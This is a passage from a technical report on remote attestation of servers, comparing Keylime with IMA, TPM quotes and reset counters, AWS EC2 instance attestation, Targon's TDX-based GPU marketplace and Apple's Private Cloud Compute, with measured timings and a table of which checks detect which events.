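- Vault, which stores secrets. It can block the failed server and replace any keys that the server had access to.

In the current version, the verifier can also send a signed notice to the agents on other servers, which then run scripts the operator has prepared. For example, a script can delete the failed server's key from the list of keys allowed to log in. The healthy servers have to do this because a compromised server could ignore the notice.

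Google's published design also revokes credentials, but only after someone notices the problem. With Keylime, an operator can automate every step from the failed quote to the loss of access.

### Measuring files with Linux IMA

Repeated quotes are more useful if the server adds new measurements after booting. The Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) does this by hashing files as the server uses them. It writes each hash to a log and extends it into PCR 10, so the verifier can check this log the same way it checks the boot log.

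The operator decides which files IMA measures. The example policy in Keylime's documentation covers programs, shared libraries and kernel modules. It leaves out several kinds of file, including everything in temporary file systems held in memory, so an attacker could run a program from one of these without leaving an entry in the log. It also leaves out the overlay file system that containers commonly use, so an operator would need a different policy to measure workloads that run in containers.

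A second policy, on the verifier, lists the acceptable hashes for each file. Keylime's documentation suggests testing the policy by running a harmless script that isn't on the list. In its example, the verifier finds 781 good entries and one unknown file, `evil_script.sh`. Because of that one file, the verifier marks the server as failed and stops polling it.

IMA records a file's contents at the moment of use and doesn't monitor the file, or the running program's memory, afterwards.

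### The 2016 speed tests

Schear and colleagues measured how long a TPM took to make a quote and how long the verifier took to check it. Their server had a physical TPM and used Xen to run virtual machines, each with a virtual TPM, a software imitation of the chip. A "deep quote" combined a quote from the virtual TPM with one from the server's physical TPM.

| Type of quote | Time to make | Time to check |
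|---|---|---|
| Hardware TPM | 725 ms | 4.64 ms |
| Virtual TPM | 68.5 ms | 4.64 ms |
| Deep quote | 1,390 ms | 5.33 ms |

Making a quote with the hardware TPM took about 156 times as long as checking it. Most of the delay therefore came from the server being attested, and a faster verifier would not shorten that part.

Obtaining the first quote and delivering V took 793 ms for a physical server and 1,555 ms for a virtual machine, which needed a deep quote. After admission, Keylime could detect a violation in 781 ms with a hardware TPM and 110 ms with a virtual one.

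These detection times are for a single check and exclude the wait before it starts. Suppose a violation occurs just after a hardware TPM has read its registers. The current check takes 781 ms and misses it, the verifier pauses for two seconds, and the next check takes another 781 ms, so detection takes about 3.6 seconds.

The 110 ms result also depends on trusting the virtual TPM, which is software. Deep quotes were meant to tie it to a physical chip, but Keylime's developers never extended them to the TPM 2.0 standard. According to the current documentation, the virtual TPMs of most hypervisors no longer have a chain of trust that starts in hardware. A customer therefore has to trust the cloud provider's software.

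In a separate capacity test, one physical server verified up to 2,500 quotes a second. The simulated nodes returned ready-made quotes immediately, so the verifier never had to wait for a TPM. With real chips, it would have to keep many requests open at once. If 300 verifier processes each handled one server at a time and waited 781 ms for the result, they would complete only about 380 checks a second. An operator could add processes or divide the servers among several verifiers.

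The researchers also tested how a verifier outside the cloud would perform by adding delays to the network. The verifier had 50 processes and checked 250 nodes. The round trip is the time a message takes to reach a node and the reply takes to return. The third column is 250 divided by the number of quotes per second.

| Round trip | Quotes a second | Average time between checks of one node | Network traffic |
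|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 937 | 0.27 s | 3.1 Mbit/s |
| 25 ms | 613 | 0.41 s | 2.0 Mbit/s |
| 50 ms | 398 | 0.63 s | 1.3 Mbit/s |
| 75 ms | 282 | 0.89 s | 0.9 Mbit/s |
| 100 ms | 208 | 1.2 s | 0.7 Mbit/s |
| 150 ms | 141 | 1.8 s | 0.5 Mbit/s |

The verifier could check every node about once every two seconds, even with a round trip of 150 ms. Each quote used about 400 bytes of traffic at every distance, although a server that also sends a long IMA log would use more.

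This test also seems to have left out TPM delays. With a 4 ms round trip, each process finished a quote in about 53 ms, less time than even a virtual TPM needed to make one. The results show how distance affects the verifier, and a real TPM would add its own delay.

### Newer measurements

*Trusting the Cloud-Native Edge*, by Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2024), reports a test of a modified version of Keylime on a laptop joining a Kubernetes cluster. The software withheld cluster credentials until the laptop passed a boot check. Attestation added an average of 10.28 seconds to the start-up time, and joining the cluster took 20.91 seconds in all.

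The 2016 figure of 0.8 seconds covers only the quote and the delivery of V, whereas the 2024 figure covers the whole start-up delay, so the two results don't show that Keylime became slower. When the researchers started the laptop with an unknown kernel, the verifier reported the failure within seven seconds and the laptop got no credentials. The system can also withdraw the permissions of a machine that fails a check after joining.

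Newer TPMs are not necessarily faster. *TPM-Attest* (2026) describes a different system, which checks Linux computers for game cheats. On a computer with a TPM in Intel's firmware, a quote took an average of 2.10 seconds over 50 runs. The IMA log had about 8,000 entries, which is realistic for a desktop after a few hours. The first check took 15 seconds in total, including 12.2 seconds to read the log and build a tree of hashes from it. Later checks processed only the new entries and took 2.98 seconds.

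With Keylime's default two-second pause between checks, a computer at this speed would complete a check about every five seconds. An operator of busy servers would also have to allow for a much longer check after each restart, unless the verifier's policy or the server's hardware shortened it.

### The push model

The verifier normally contacts the servers, so each server has to keep a network port open for it. FOSDEM's *Secure Push Attestation with Extensible REST APIs*, the notice for a conference talk, describes a new mode that removes this requirement. In this push model, the server contacts the verifier:

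1. The agent reports which kinds of evidence and cryptographic methods it supports.
2. The verifier replies with a nonce, its choice of methods and a deadline.
3. The agent sends the quote and any logs that the verifier requested.
4. The verifier confirms receipt immediately and checks the evidence in the background.

This helps with servers behind a firewall, but the verifier no longer controls when it checks a server. It uses a time limit to detect servers that stop reporting. Once a server exceeds the limit, the verifier rejects further evidence from it until the server registers again or an administrator reactivates it.

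The default settings appear to conflict. The agent waits 60 seconds between reports, but the verifier's time limit is five times its two-second interval, or 10 seconds. If both settings applied as written, a healthy server would exceed the limit after every report. The verifier can set the time of an agent's next report, which may avoid the problem. Keylime still advises operators to keep the agent's interval shorter than the limit.

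In June 2026, Keylime still called the push model experimental. Its documentation gives no speed or capacity measurements for the push model, so the 2016 results may not apply to it.

### Bolted: an airlock for rented servers

Keylime's best-documented use in admitting physical servers is Bolted, a prototype from Boston University, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and other institutions. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues, 2019) describes the system. Bolted lets a customer build an enclave, here meaning a private group of rented servers, and check each server before it joins.

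The cloud provider first puts the server on an isolated network, called an airlock, where a compromised server can't reach the others. The server starts minimal firmware and downloads the Keylime agent, and the customer's own verifier checks the measurements. If the server passes, the provider's software connects it to the enclave, where it starts the customer's operating system. If it fails, it goes into a pool of rejected servers.

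The provider also publishes the TPM endorsement key of each server, so a customer can confirm that a quote comes from the server it reserved. The customer still has to trust the provider for physical security and control of the network switches. It has to trust only about 3,000 lines of the provider's code. The check didn't cover the firmware of graphics processors, network cards or management controllers.

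*A Secure Cloud with Minimal Provider Trust* (Mosayyebzadeh, Ravago and colleagues, 2018) reports that attestation added about 25% to the time needed to prepare a server. In an early prototype, preparing one Dell server with standard firmware took under four minutes without attestation and just over five minutes with it.

The researchers saved more time than this by replacing much of the standard firmware with LinuxBoot, a small version of Linux. In the fuller study, a server with LinuxBoot was ready in under three minutes without attestation and in under four with it. Customers can also compile LinuxBoot themselves and compare the result with the measurements, so they don't have to depend on a supplier's reference values.

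A customer that did not trust the provider's network and storage could also encrypt both. On standard firmware, this raised the total to about seven minutes, still 1.6 times faster than Foreman, a common installation tool that made no security checks.

When several servers joined at once, the time per server stayed fairly steady up to eight servers and rose substantially at 16, partly because the prototype had only one airlock. If each server occupied the airlock for one minute, admitting 1,000 servers would take almost 17 hours. The 16 servers in this test had no hardware TPMs, so the researchers used software TPMs and imitated the delay of a real chip.

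Bolted could also keep checking a server after admission. The researchers ran a script that was not on the approved list, and Keylime detected it in under a second. Keylime then notified the other servers to stop accepting the failed server's IPsec key. The whole process took about three seconds, after which the server could no longer communicate with the enclave.

Researchers tested IMA's effect on speed by compiling the Linux kernel while IMA measured every program that ran and every file the administrator account read. They chose this task because it uses a very large number of files, but found no noticeable slowdown.

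The encryption that made the three-second cutoff possible slowed the servers much more. With IPsec, a benchmark with little communication between servers ran about 18% slower, while the most communication-heavy one took about three times as long. An operator that can't accept this slowdown could instead reconfigure the network switches to remove a server that fails a check, an option the researchers also list.

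### IBM Cloud's deployment

IBM was using Keylime in its commercial cloud by July 2021, partly to meet requirements such as FedRAMP, the US government's security program for cloud services. Peters and Almasi (2021), of Red Hat and IBM, announced the deployment in *IBM implements remote attestation on Linux with a hardware root-of-trust using Keylime*.

Every server had to pass attestation before it could run any customer's work. IBM kept challenging servers during normal operation and made any that failed unavailable to customers. IBM Cloud is therefore a documented commercial case of both admission and recurring checks.

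The announcement doesn't give the interval between challenges, the number of servers or the failure rate, all of which affect how much the recurring checks achieved. It also doesn't explain what happened to work already running on a server that failed a check. Withdrawing a server from the pool would prevent new customers from getting it, but wouldn't necessarily stop the current customer's programs.

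The deployment covered only measured boot, so a repeated quote contained the hashes of the firmware and operating system the server had loaded when it last started. IBM planned to add IMA and an audit system that could prove when each attestation happened, and to expand the deployment quickly to its whole fleet.

Keylime has since gained features that match the audit plan. Its *Additional Reading* lists two articles on "durable attestation", including one from 2023 whose authors include Peters and Almasi. The current software has settings for storing evidence permanently, entering it in a public-style log and getting timestamps from an outside service. An auditor could then re-examine old evidence instead of relying on the verifier's earlier results. All three settings are blank by default, and it is unclear whether IBM uses them or has turned on IMA across its cloud.

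### False alarms after updates

An operator that turns on IMA also has to keep its list of approved files up to date. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a paper on attesting client programs, summarizes an earlier experiment with Keylime and IMA in which unexpected operating system updates made healthy machines fail attestation. The experiment also found five ways an attacker could avoid detection by IMA. According to *PRA-TLS*, generating the list dynamically reduces these problems.

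Suppose a server automatically installs a security update at 3 a.m. that replaces 40 programs, but the verifier's list still has the old hashes. The next time the server runs one of these programs, IMA records an unknown hash and the server fails its next check. With automatic revocation, it could be off the network a few seconds later. If 1,000 servers install the update at the same time, they could all be cut off before anyone reads the first alert.

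Boot measurements cause similar problems, though less often. For large fleets, the Keylime project recommends checking each entry in the boot log separately, as Garrett did, instead of comparing whole PCR values. PCR 1, for example, can differ between identical servers that boot over the network, because its value depends on the network card's address.

For ordinary files, an operator can calculate the new hashes and add them to the list before installing an update. The operator must then control when updates happen, so servers can't fetch them on their own. Keylime can also accept any file with a valid signature from a trusted supplier, so signed updates pass without a change to the list. However, an attacker could then replace a program with an older, vulnerable version, because the supplier's signature on it is still valid. Secure boot has the same weakness with old bootloaders.

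Operators could also respond less drastically to some failures. In the 2016 design, the verifier's notice includes the type of violation, so the certificate authority can apply different rules to each type. It might immediately revoke the certificate of a server with an unknown kernel but give staff ten minutes to examine an unknown file. If the file turned out to be malicious, the delay would add up to ten minutes to the exposure time.

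## Gates controlled by someone other than the machine's owner

In Google's and Azure's data centers, one company owns the servers, decides what they must boot and runs the verifier. When somebody else sets the condition, the check may be meant to restrain the owner, who still controls the building and the power and has physical access to the chips. The other party has only the attestation evidence and whatever it can withhold from a server that fails. Bolted, a prototype by Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues, lets customers check a cloud provider's physical servers and withhold the key to encrypted storage and the private network from any that fail.

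Three newer systems work on the same principle:

| System | Who owns the server | Who sets the condition | What a server gets only if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon EC2 instance attestation | Amazon | The customer | Use of the customer's encryption key |
| Targon, a marketplace for GPU servers | Independent providers | Manifold Labs, which runs the marketplace | The key to its disk, then paid work |
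| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple and, since June 2026, Google | Apple, through the software on users' devices | Users' requests |

Each system also depends on whoever holds the root key, the key at the top of the chain that certifies the evidence. That party could certify a false measurement, no matter how strict the policy is.

### Amazon: a condition in the customer's key policy

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out virtual machines called instances. Customers could already configure an instance so that their own administrators had no access to it, but they could not verify that a particular instance was configured that way. On September 23, 2025, AWS announced EC2 instance attestation, which lets customers verify this, including on instances with GPUs and other AI chips (AWS, 2025).

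The procedure, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation*, runs as follows:

1. The customer builds a disk image and computes its reference values.
2. The customer writes these values into the policy of a key in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), which stores encryption keys and carries out operations with them.
3. The customer starts an instance from the image. The instance has a NitroTPM, Amazon's virtual TPM.
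4. Software on the instance obtains an attestation document, which contains the boot measurements and a public key that the customer supplies.
5. The instance attaches this document to its request to use the KMS key.
6. KMS compares the measurements with the policy. If they match, it carries out the operation and encrypts the reply with the public key in the document.

Suppose a company encrypts a model's weights, and the instance needs KMS to decrypt the key that opens them. An administrator who copies the attestation document to a laptop and sends the same request gets a reply the laptop cannot decrypt, because the private key is still on the instance. Besides decryption, AWS supports attested requests for new data keys, key pairs, shared secrets and random numbers, and customers can monitor all these requests in their logs.

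KMS applies the policy to every request, so a customer who learns that an image is vulnerable can delete its reference values and block the next request from any instance running it, without waiting for a restart as a sealed credential would require. But the instance can keep using any key it has already received, so the deletion would not affect an application that fetches one key at start-up and never contacts KMS again.

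AWS's *Attestable AMIs* states that the measurements reflect the initial boot. They don't change between requests, as with a TPM quote that covers only the boot. If an instance requests a key every hour for 30 days, KMS checks the same boot 720 times.

If a change persists on disk, the measurements differ after a restart, and KMS refuses the instance. Customers therefore need a system that returns to its original state at each restart. AWS recommends a read-only file system that keeps any changes in memory, so they are lost on restart.

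If the customer's image includes a remote login, an administrator can log in after boot and read the decrypted data, and the measurements will still match. AWS offers a sample image with no interactive access, but makes customers responsible for their own configuration. Control of the key policy matters just as much, because anyone who can edit it can add the measurements of a different image. An outside company that wants to restrict how the customer uses the company's data would do better to keep the key in its own AWS account.

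Amazon supplies the server, the virtual TPM and the key service, KMS. The documentation describes no independent root of trust that would let a customer detect Amazon producing a false attestation document or ignoring the policy in KMS. The feature can therefore protect a customer from its own staff, or a third party from the customer, but both the customer and the third party have to trust Amazon.

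A refusal mainly hurts the customer, whose application can't decrypt its data. Amazon loses little, because the customer has rented the instance either way. If the customer forgets to add a new image's reference values to the policy, every instance started from that image will be refused.

### Targon: GPU servers from anonymous owners

On Targon, anyone with suitable hardware can offer a GPU server and earn money when customers use it. The providers are anonymous, and nobody vets them. In a July 2026 paper from Manifold Labs and Intel, *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, Patidar, Bindra and colleagues describe how the platform, which is already in production, tries to protect customers from the owners of the machines.

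The design relies on Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), a processor feature that encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the host's operating system and hypervisor can't read it. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential virtual machine. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a similar mode that extends the protection to data on the GPU.

The provider cannot build this virtual machine. It has to obtain one from Manifold and pass a check before the machine will start:

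1. Manifold copies a standard Ubuntu image, adds its attestation agent and encrypts the disk with a new random key.
2. It calculates the measurement that this machine should report, and stores it with the disk key in a key broker, a service that releases keys only under set conditions.
3. The provider downloads the machine and starts it.
4. The agent runs before the disk is open. It obtains a quote from the processor, covering the firmware, the kernel and the small file system that the agent runs from.
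5. The broker sends the quote to Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service, and compares the measurements with the stored ones.
6. If everything matches, the broker releases the disk key in a form that only this agent in this virtual machine can use.

If the provider has altered the kernel, the measurement differs, the disk stays encrypted and the launch stops. The broker must be available at every boot, as must the verifier in Keylime's original design.

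### The GPU report inside the processor's quote

After boot, Targon repeats its checks about every 72 minutes. Independent participants called validators start each round by sending a nonce. Software in the virtual machine gets a signed report from NVIDIA's attestation tools confirming that the GPUs are genuine and in confidential mode. It then places the report and a description of the hardware in the field of the TDX quote reserved for user data.

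If the quote and the GPU report are separate documents, a dishonest provider might pair a good quote from one server with a good GPU report from another. Nesting the GPU report in the quote makes this harder, because the processor's signature then also covers the GPU report, and the measured software inside the virtual machine fills in the relevant field of the quote. That field holds only 64 bytes, according to *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), so it presumably contains a hash of the GPU report, with the report itself sent alongside.

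The validators have no access to Intel's service, so they pass the evidence to the broker. The broker has Intel check the quote, then compares the measurements and examines the GPU report. A server that passes can receive work, while one that fails goes offline at once and Kubernetes moves its jobs to other servers. Patidar and colleagues describe the GPU check only as part of these rounds, so a server with an unacceptable GPU could apparently open its disk but would get no jobs.

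A server checked every 72 minutes is checked 20 times a day, or 1,800 times over a 90-day rental. NVIDIA's cluster software might run no checks in that period. A server that leaves the approved state just after a check could keep its place for up to 72 minutes.

The broker also ties each virtual machine to the internet address from which it first passed the check. This should make it harder for a provider to copy the encrypted disk to another site and start it there. But several servers behind one router can share an address, so it doesn't identify a particular machine. The rule also penalizes honest providers, because if the address changes for any reason, the virtual machine becomes permanently inaccessible and the provider has to request a new one.

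### Overhead and physical access

Patidar and colleagues mention a small performance overhead but report no measurements. *OpenPcc* (2026) reports timings for a research system that used TDX, one NVIDIA H100 GPU and the same Intel verification service. A combined check of the processor and GPU took 2.03 seconds, or 3.3 seconds on a cold start. Even if all work stopped for two seconds every 72 minutes, the system would lose only about 0.05% of its working time. The check might take longer on a server with eight GPUs.

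Encrypting the memory and the traffic to the GPU slows the system more than the checks do. In the median test of a small language model, the protected system took 6.7% longer than the unprotected one to produce the first word and generated the rest 3.8% more slowly. The largest increase in time to the first word was 29%, for a single short prompt that gave the GPU little work. These figures are for answering prompts, so they may not apply to training.

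The design's security depends on an assumption about physical access. Patidar and colleagues grant the provider full physical control of the host, but they assume that Intel's and NVIDIA's chips enforce their protections correctly, and they exclude attacks outside the chipmakers' threat models. According to the blockchain research group Flashbots, researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on this kind of hardware, and its makers treat those attacks as out of scope. Excluding them may be reasonable in a guarded data center, but it is much harder to accept when the server belongs to a stranger with a financial interest in it. The quote can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't show where the machine is.

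### Whom Targon's customers have to trust

Intel and NVIDIA hold the root keys, so the provider can't forge evidence without breaking their hardware or stealing those keys. Manifold writes the policy, builds the image and chooses the agent that runs inside it. The design also depends on Manifold's key broker, since whoever controls the broker could release any disk key. The paper's list of trusted components includes Intel's verification service but not the broker. Customers cannot yet check a server for themselves, so they rely on Manifold's statement that the check took place. Patidar and colleagues leave customer verification to future work.

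Yang and colleagues, from the phone maker OPPO and the cloud company Phala, let the user check more. Their system runs several programs in one confidential virtual machine. During setup, it admits system components with special privileges and records its own configuration in a measurement register. It then freezes the register and rejects any further program that requests such privileges, and this change can't be undone. When a program needs to prove its identity, the processor signs a new quote containing a hash of the program's full specification. An outsider can compute the same hash and confirm which program is running and which operating system is underneath. The service that issues the keys also runs in a protected environment and must attest itself before other machines interact with it.

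In either design, the owner can still switch the server off, delay its traffic or watch how much data goes in and out. On Targon, switching it off would cost the owner money, because validators calculate payments in 72-minute rounds based on which servers passed. If each round pays the same, a server that misses one loses 5% of its income for the day. Amazon faces no such penalty when KMS refuses an instance.

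### Apple: no request without a public record of the software

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. A server has to read a request to answer it, so encrypting the request in transit does not protect it on the server. *Private Cloud Compute*, a design overview Apple wrote before the launch, describes a system in which the user's device is the final gate. The device encrypts its request only to servers, called nodes, whose attested software appears in a public log. Apple can add entries to the log but cannot remove one without detection.

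Before this, each node needs a certificate. Apple photographs the components in high resolution during manufacturing, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server arrives at the data center, several teams compare records from independent sources while an outside observer monitors the process. A signing ceremony follows, which Apple describes in an audit report by EY (2026). The certificate authority is offline, several people must take part, and one ceremony may cover thousands of nodes. A software toolkit runs the checks and compares each node's measurements with the approved ones in the log. A node must pass all five validation checks to get its certificate.

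EY concluded that the controls were effective from May 2025 through April 2026. Some nodes are in buildings run by Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, and the audit did not test physical security there.

### What happens to a node's keys

The certificate covers keys rooted in an identifier inside the Secure Enclave, the security processor built into Apple's chips. Apple says nobody can copy or extract the keys that decrypt requests.

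Apple's overview gives no expiry period for the certificate or the decryption keys. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies the decryption keys as periodically refreshed rather than tied to a single request, but doesn't give a period either.

The Secure Enclave creates new random encryption keys for a node's data volume at every boot and never stores them, so a reboot makes anything the node wrote to that volume unreadable. Apple's overview doesn't explain whether the node also replaces the keys it uses to decrypt requests. The node's certified identity probably survives a reboot because it is rooted in the chip.

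In the system that *OpenPcc* presents, a node creates a new key pair whenever it starts. The token that attests to the public key is valid for 300 seconds. A device reuses the verified key during that time, then needs a new check.

### From the phone to the node

When a user asks for something that needs PCC, the request goes through these steps:

1. The device contacts the service through a relay that another company operates, which hides the user's internet address from Apple.
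2. A load balancer proposes a small set of nodes that are likely to be free.
3. The device checks each node's certificate and attestation, and looks for the measurements in the public log.
4. It encrypts the request's key separately to each node that passes.
5. One of these nodes decrypts the request, answers it and deletes the data.

The encryption in step 4 must use a key that the attestation covers. Otherwise, as Gu and colleagues explain, an attacker could read the request at a substitute server and forward it to the genuine one. The user wouldn't notice, because the expected answer would still arrive.

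Apple's threat model includes an attacker who physically breaks into a node and extracts data. The relay and the small set of nodes limit what the attacker could gain. If each device encrypts to 20 of 10,000 nodes, and the nodes are chosen evenly, one compromised node could decrypt 0.2% of requests, and the attacker could not choose whose. Targon's design has no comparable fallback if a provider defeats the hardware protections.

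The user's device does not check every node that may handle the data. Apple's security guide has a chapter on "transitive trust", in which one node validates others on the device's behalf. This description comes from a copy of the guide's contents page kept by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents.

### What Apple could still do

The user's device enforces the condition, but Apple writes the device's software, approves the builds that go into the log and controls the certificate authority. *OpenPcc* criticizes this arrangement because Apple, the operator, is also the root of trust. If Apple approved a build that secretly kept users' requests, devices would accept it. The log would keep a permanent record of the build's measurements, and Apple has promised to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it. This makes misconduct easier to discover but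 doesn't prevent it, and a harmful build could be in use for up to 90 days before outsiders could examine it.

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and confirmed that it validates a node's attestation. But Apple publishes only part of the source code, and outsiders cannot rebuild the programs to confirm that they match it. In the published code, a node checks the signature on a token showing that the device may use Private Cloud Compute. In the researchers' tests, however, nodes accepted tokens with the signature blanked out, so this check seems to have been off.

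That flaw did not let anyone use PCC without a valid one-time token, but it shows that reading the published code can give someone the wrong idea of what a node does. The guide's contents page also lists settings that Apple can change while a node is running. It is unknown whether one of them explains the missing check.

If a node fails attestation, devices send it nothing, and Apple loses that node's capacity. If Apple installed an unlogged build on every node, the whole service would stop.

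### Private Cloud Compute on Google's machines

Until June 2026, Apple owned all the Private Cloud Compute (PCC) servers and set their policy. That month, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run on Google Cloud servers with Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan chips. Apple still approves all the software, and its devices accept nothing else. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), writing for Google, describe the platform as a joint effort built to meet Apple's goals.

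Apple requires more of Google than Targon requires of its providers. Targon treats the host's software as hostile and relies on TDX to keep it out. Apple also relies on that protection, but extends its transparency rules to everything from the host's firmware to the application and keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the PCC fleet. For any component that could leak user data, Apple requires evidence that traces back to at least two roots of trust from independent vendors.

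With two roots, stealing one vendor's signing key is not enough to fake the evidence. This arrangement is weaker against the owner of the building, who has physical access to both vendors' chips. It also makes users rely on more companies, as *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) notes. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections during a preview in summer 2026.

Google can switch its servers off, but it can't change their software without losing Apple's traffic. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) reports that the companies have not disclosed the financial terms, so the cost to Google of losing that traffic is unknown. The article also quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who asks what happens if a government makes a demand of Google that it could not make of Apple. An order to Google alone could not produce software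 that Apple's devices would accept, because Apple must approve that software. The order might compel Google to give investigators physical access to the servers, and users would then depend on the chips' resistance to tampering and on Apple's measures against targeting individuals.

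## What boot-time and repeated checks each detect

The systems described so far check machines at different moments, and few of them collect anything new about a server while it runs a long job.

| System | What triggers a check | What the check covers | What happens on failure | Checks during a long job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's sealed credential | Each boot | Firmware and software loaded at boot | Credential stays encrypted until repair | None |
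| Google's scheduler challenge | Defined points, including just before a job | Identity and boot measurements of each root of trust | No jobs, then automatic reimaging | None published |
| Microsoft Azure | Joining the fleet, then an unpublished schedule | Boot log, including secure boot keys and debug settings | Blocked communication, then an investigation | No interval published; rules for drivers stay in force |
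| LinkedIn | An agent's request for a certificate | Ownership of the TPM | No certificate | No integrity check at any time |
| NVIDIA Infra Controller | Joining a site, release by a tenant, or a status change while idle | Boot registers chosen by the operator | No certificates, and a retry every minute | None |
| IBM Cloud in 2021 | Admission, then repeated challenges | Boot measurements | Server leaves the customer pool | Yes, at an unpublished interval |
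| Keylime with IMA | Admission, then a timer | Boot measurements and files used since boot | Alert, and revocation if the operator has set it up | Yes, seconds apart by default |
| AWS instance attestation | Each request to use a protected key | Boot measurements | Key service refuses the request | Only when the program requests a key |
| Targon | Start-up, then every 72 minutes or so | Boot measurements and a GPU report | Disk stays locked, or server goes offline | Yes |
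| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Each user's request | The node's attested software | Device sends the node nothing | Each job is a single request |

Only IBM Cloud, Keylime and Targon keep checking servers regardless of what the workload does. Of these, only Keylime with IMA measures the files a server uses after booting, though Targon collects a new GPU report in each round.

### Three practices called continuous attestation

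Suppliers use the word "continuous" loosely. Peters and Almasi (2021) applied it to IBM's deployment, which repeated quotes of the boot measurements. SUSE, a Linux supplier, uses it for a Keylime verifier that also collects the IMA log of files used since boot. Frequent credential renewal can give a similar impression of constant checking. The difference lies in what the verifier receives:

- Repeating a boot quote gives the verifier a new signature on the measurements from the last boot.
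- Quoting runtime measurements adds entries for programs and files that the server has used since the previous quote.
- Renewing a credential gives the server a new certificate. The verifier receives nothing unless the issuer requires evidence with the request.

An issuer that requires attestation evidence for renewal checks the machine each time it renews the certificate. IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a draft standard, deals with how an issuer can tell that the evidence in a certificate request is recent, though recent evidence may still describe only the machine's state at boot.

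### What a repeated boot quote adds

In the toy example, an approved boot leaves the register at 420. A verifier that requests a quote every hour for 30 days receives 720 signatures on 420, because only a restart clears the register. A program could extend a boot register long after the boot, but this would only make a healthy server fail the check. Microsoft says Azure's Trusted Launch feature also submits boot measurements periodically for customers' virtual machines that use it.

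Repeating the check has some value because a valid reply shows that the server's TPM has power and is reachable. The verifier can also apply a new policy to the old measurements, as Google's scheduler does when a machine is still running a withdrawn kernel.

Each quote also contains evidence of restarts. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the specification for TPM 2.0, defines a 32-bit counter called resetCount, which the TPM keeps when the power is off. The counter rises by one whenever the TPM starts up without any saved state, and the TPM includes it in everything it attests. Suppose a verifier requests quotes at 10:00 and 11:00:

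| Time | Event | Register | resetCount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Verifier receives a quote | 420 | 57 |
| 10:10 | Server restarts with an unapproved kernel | 451 | 58 |
| 10:50 | Server restarts with the approved kernel | 420 | 59 |
| 11:00 | Verifier receives a quote | 420 | 59 |

A verifier that checked only the register would miss the 40 minutes under the unapproved kernel. *On reporting of the time of attestation measurements* calls this a reboot attack, in which someone puts the machine into a correct state only when a check is due. The counter shows the two restarts but not what ran between them, and two restarts for maintenance would produce the same count. An operator therefore has to compare the count with its maintenance records and investigate any restart they don't explain.

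Detecting a restart does not require frequent checks. The counter is cumulative, so a single quote at the end of a 30-day job would reveal a restart on day 3. Hourly checks would reveal it sooner.

A TPM that resumes from sleep, or starts again with some of its state saved, increases a separate counter called restartCount. That counter returns to zero whenever resetCount increases, so the verifier needs to compare both. With some attestation keys, the TPM protects privacy by adding a constant to each counter before signing. This hides the true count, but the verifier can still detect changes in it. Clearing the TPM sets resetCount to zero. These rules come from the 2019 text. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists a version from March 2025, which is also no longer the latest.

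The counter records restarts of the TPM, not of the main processor. Someone with physical access who managed to reset only the TPM while an unapproved kernel kept running could send it the approved hashes again. The register would return to 420 and the counter would rise by one, as after an ordinary restart.

### Four events

The table compares a single check at boot with the three practices. Its entries apply when the policy covers the relevant registers and the reference values are correct.

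| Event | Single check at boot | Repeated boot quote | Repeated quote with IMA | Renewal without new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the firmware before boot | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it, if the verifier also checks the boot log | Misses it |
| The server restarts with other software | Detects it only if the restart triggers a new check | Detects it at the next quote | Detects it at the next quote | Misses it |
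| An unapproved program starts after boot | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it, if IMA measures that file | Misses it |
| An exploit changes only memory | Misses it | Misses it | Usually misses it | Misses it |

Sealing a server's credential makes every restart a new check, whereas a server that keeps its credential in an ordinary file could use it while running any kernel until the next quote.

Runtime measurement is the only one of these methods that detects a new program. In an example from Red Hat's *Deploying Keylime for runtime monitoring*, a server runs an unapproved script, and the timestamps put the failed quote two seconds after the last successful check. Any program can add false entries to the log because the TPM does not check where a measurement comes from. According to Keylime's documentation, this is harmless for detecting changed files, since a false entry doesn't hide a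 true one.

An operator can also extend the boot check to files used after boot. AWS recommends dm-verity, which hashes the blocks of a read-only disk image. The resulting hash goes in the kernel's start-up options, which the server measures at boot. The kernel can then check the disk against that hash while the server runs, so nobody can replace a program on the disk unnoticed. The check doesn't cover newly written files, which AWS's setup keeps in memory, so an attacker could still run a program from there.

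Every method can miss the exploit in the last row. It leaves the boot registers unchanged, and the server's credential is already open and renews as usual. A malformed network packet can overwrite part of the running kernel without the server opening a new file for IMA to hash.

From then on, the attacker controls the part of the system that makes the IMA measurements and could start further programs without recording them. Keylime's threat model excludes this situation. In that model, an attacker may control a server's files and memory but not the components that take the measurements, which for IMA include the Linux kernel.

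If an attacker has to run an unapproved program to take over the kernel, IMA can record the program before the takeover, and the attacker can't undo the resulting change to the register. Blocking the server's replies would only delay the attestation failure. An attacker who enters through an approved program that is already running may leave no such record.

### How long a failed machine keeps its access

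The exposure time covers the worst case, in which a machine stops meeting the policy just after a check has read its registers. If a failed check leads to revocation, the exposure time is

E = I + V + R + C

- I is the interval between checks.
- V is the time needed to obtain and verify the evidence.
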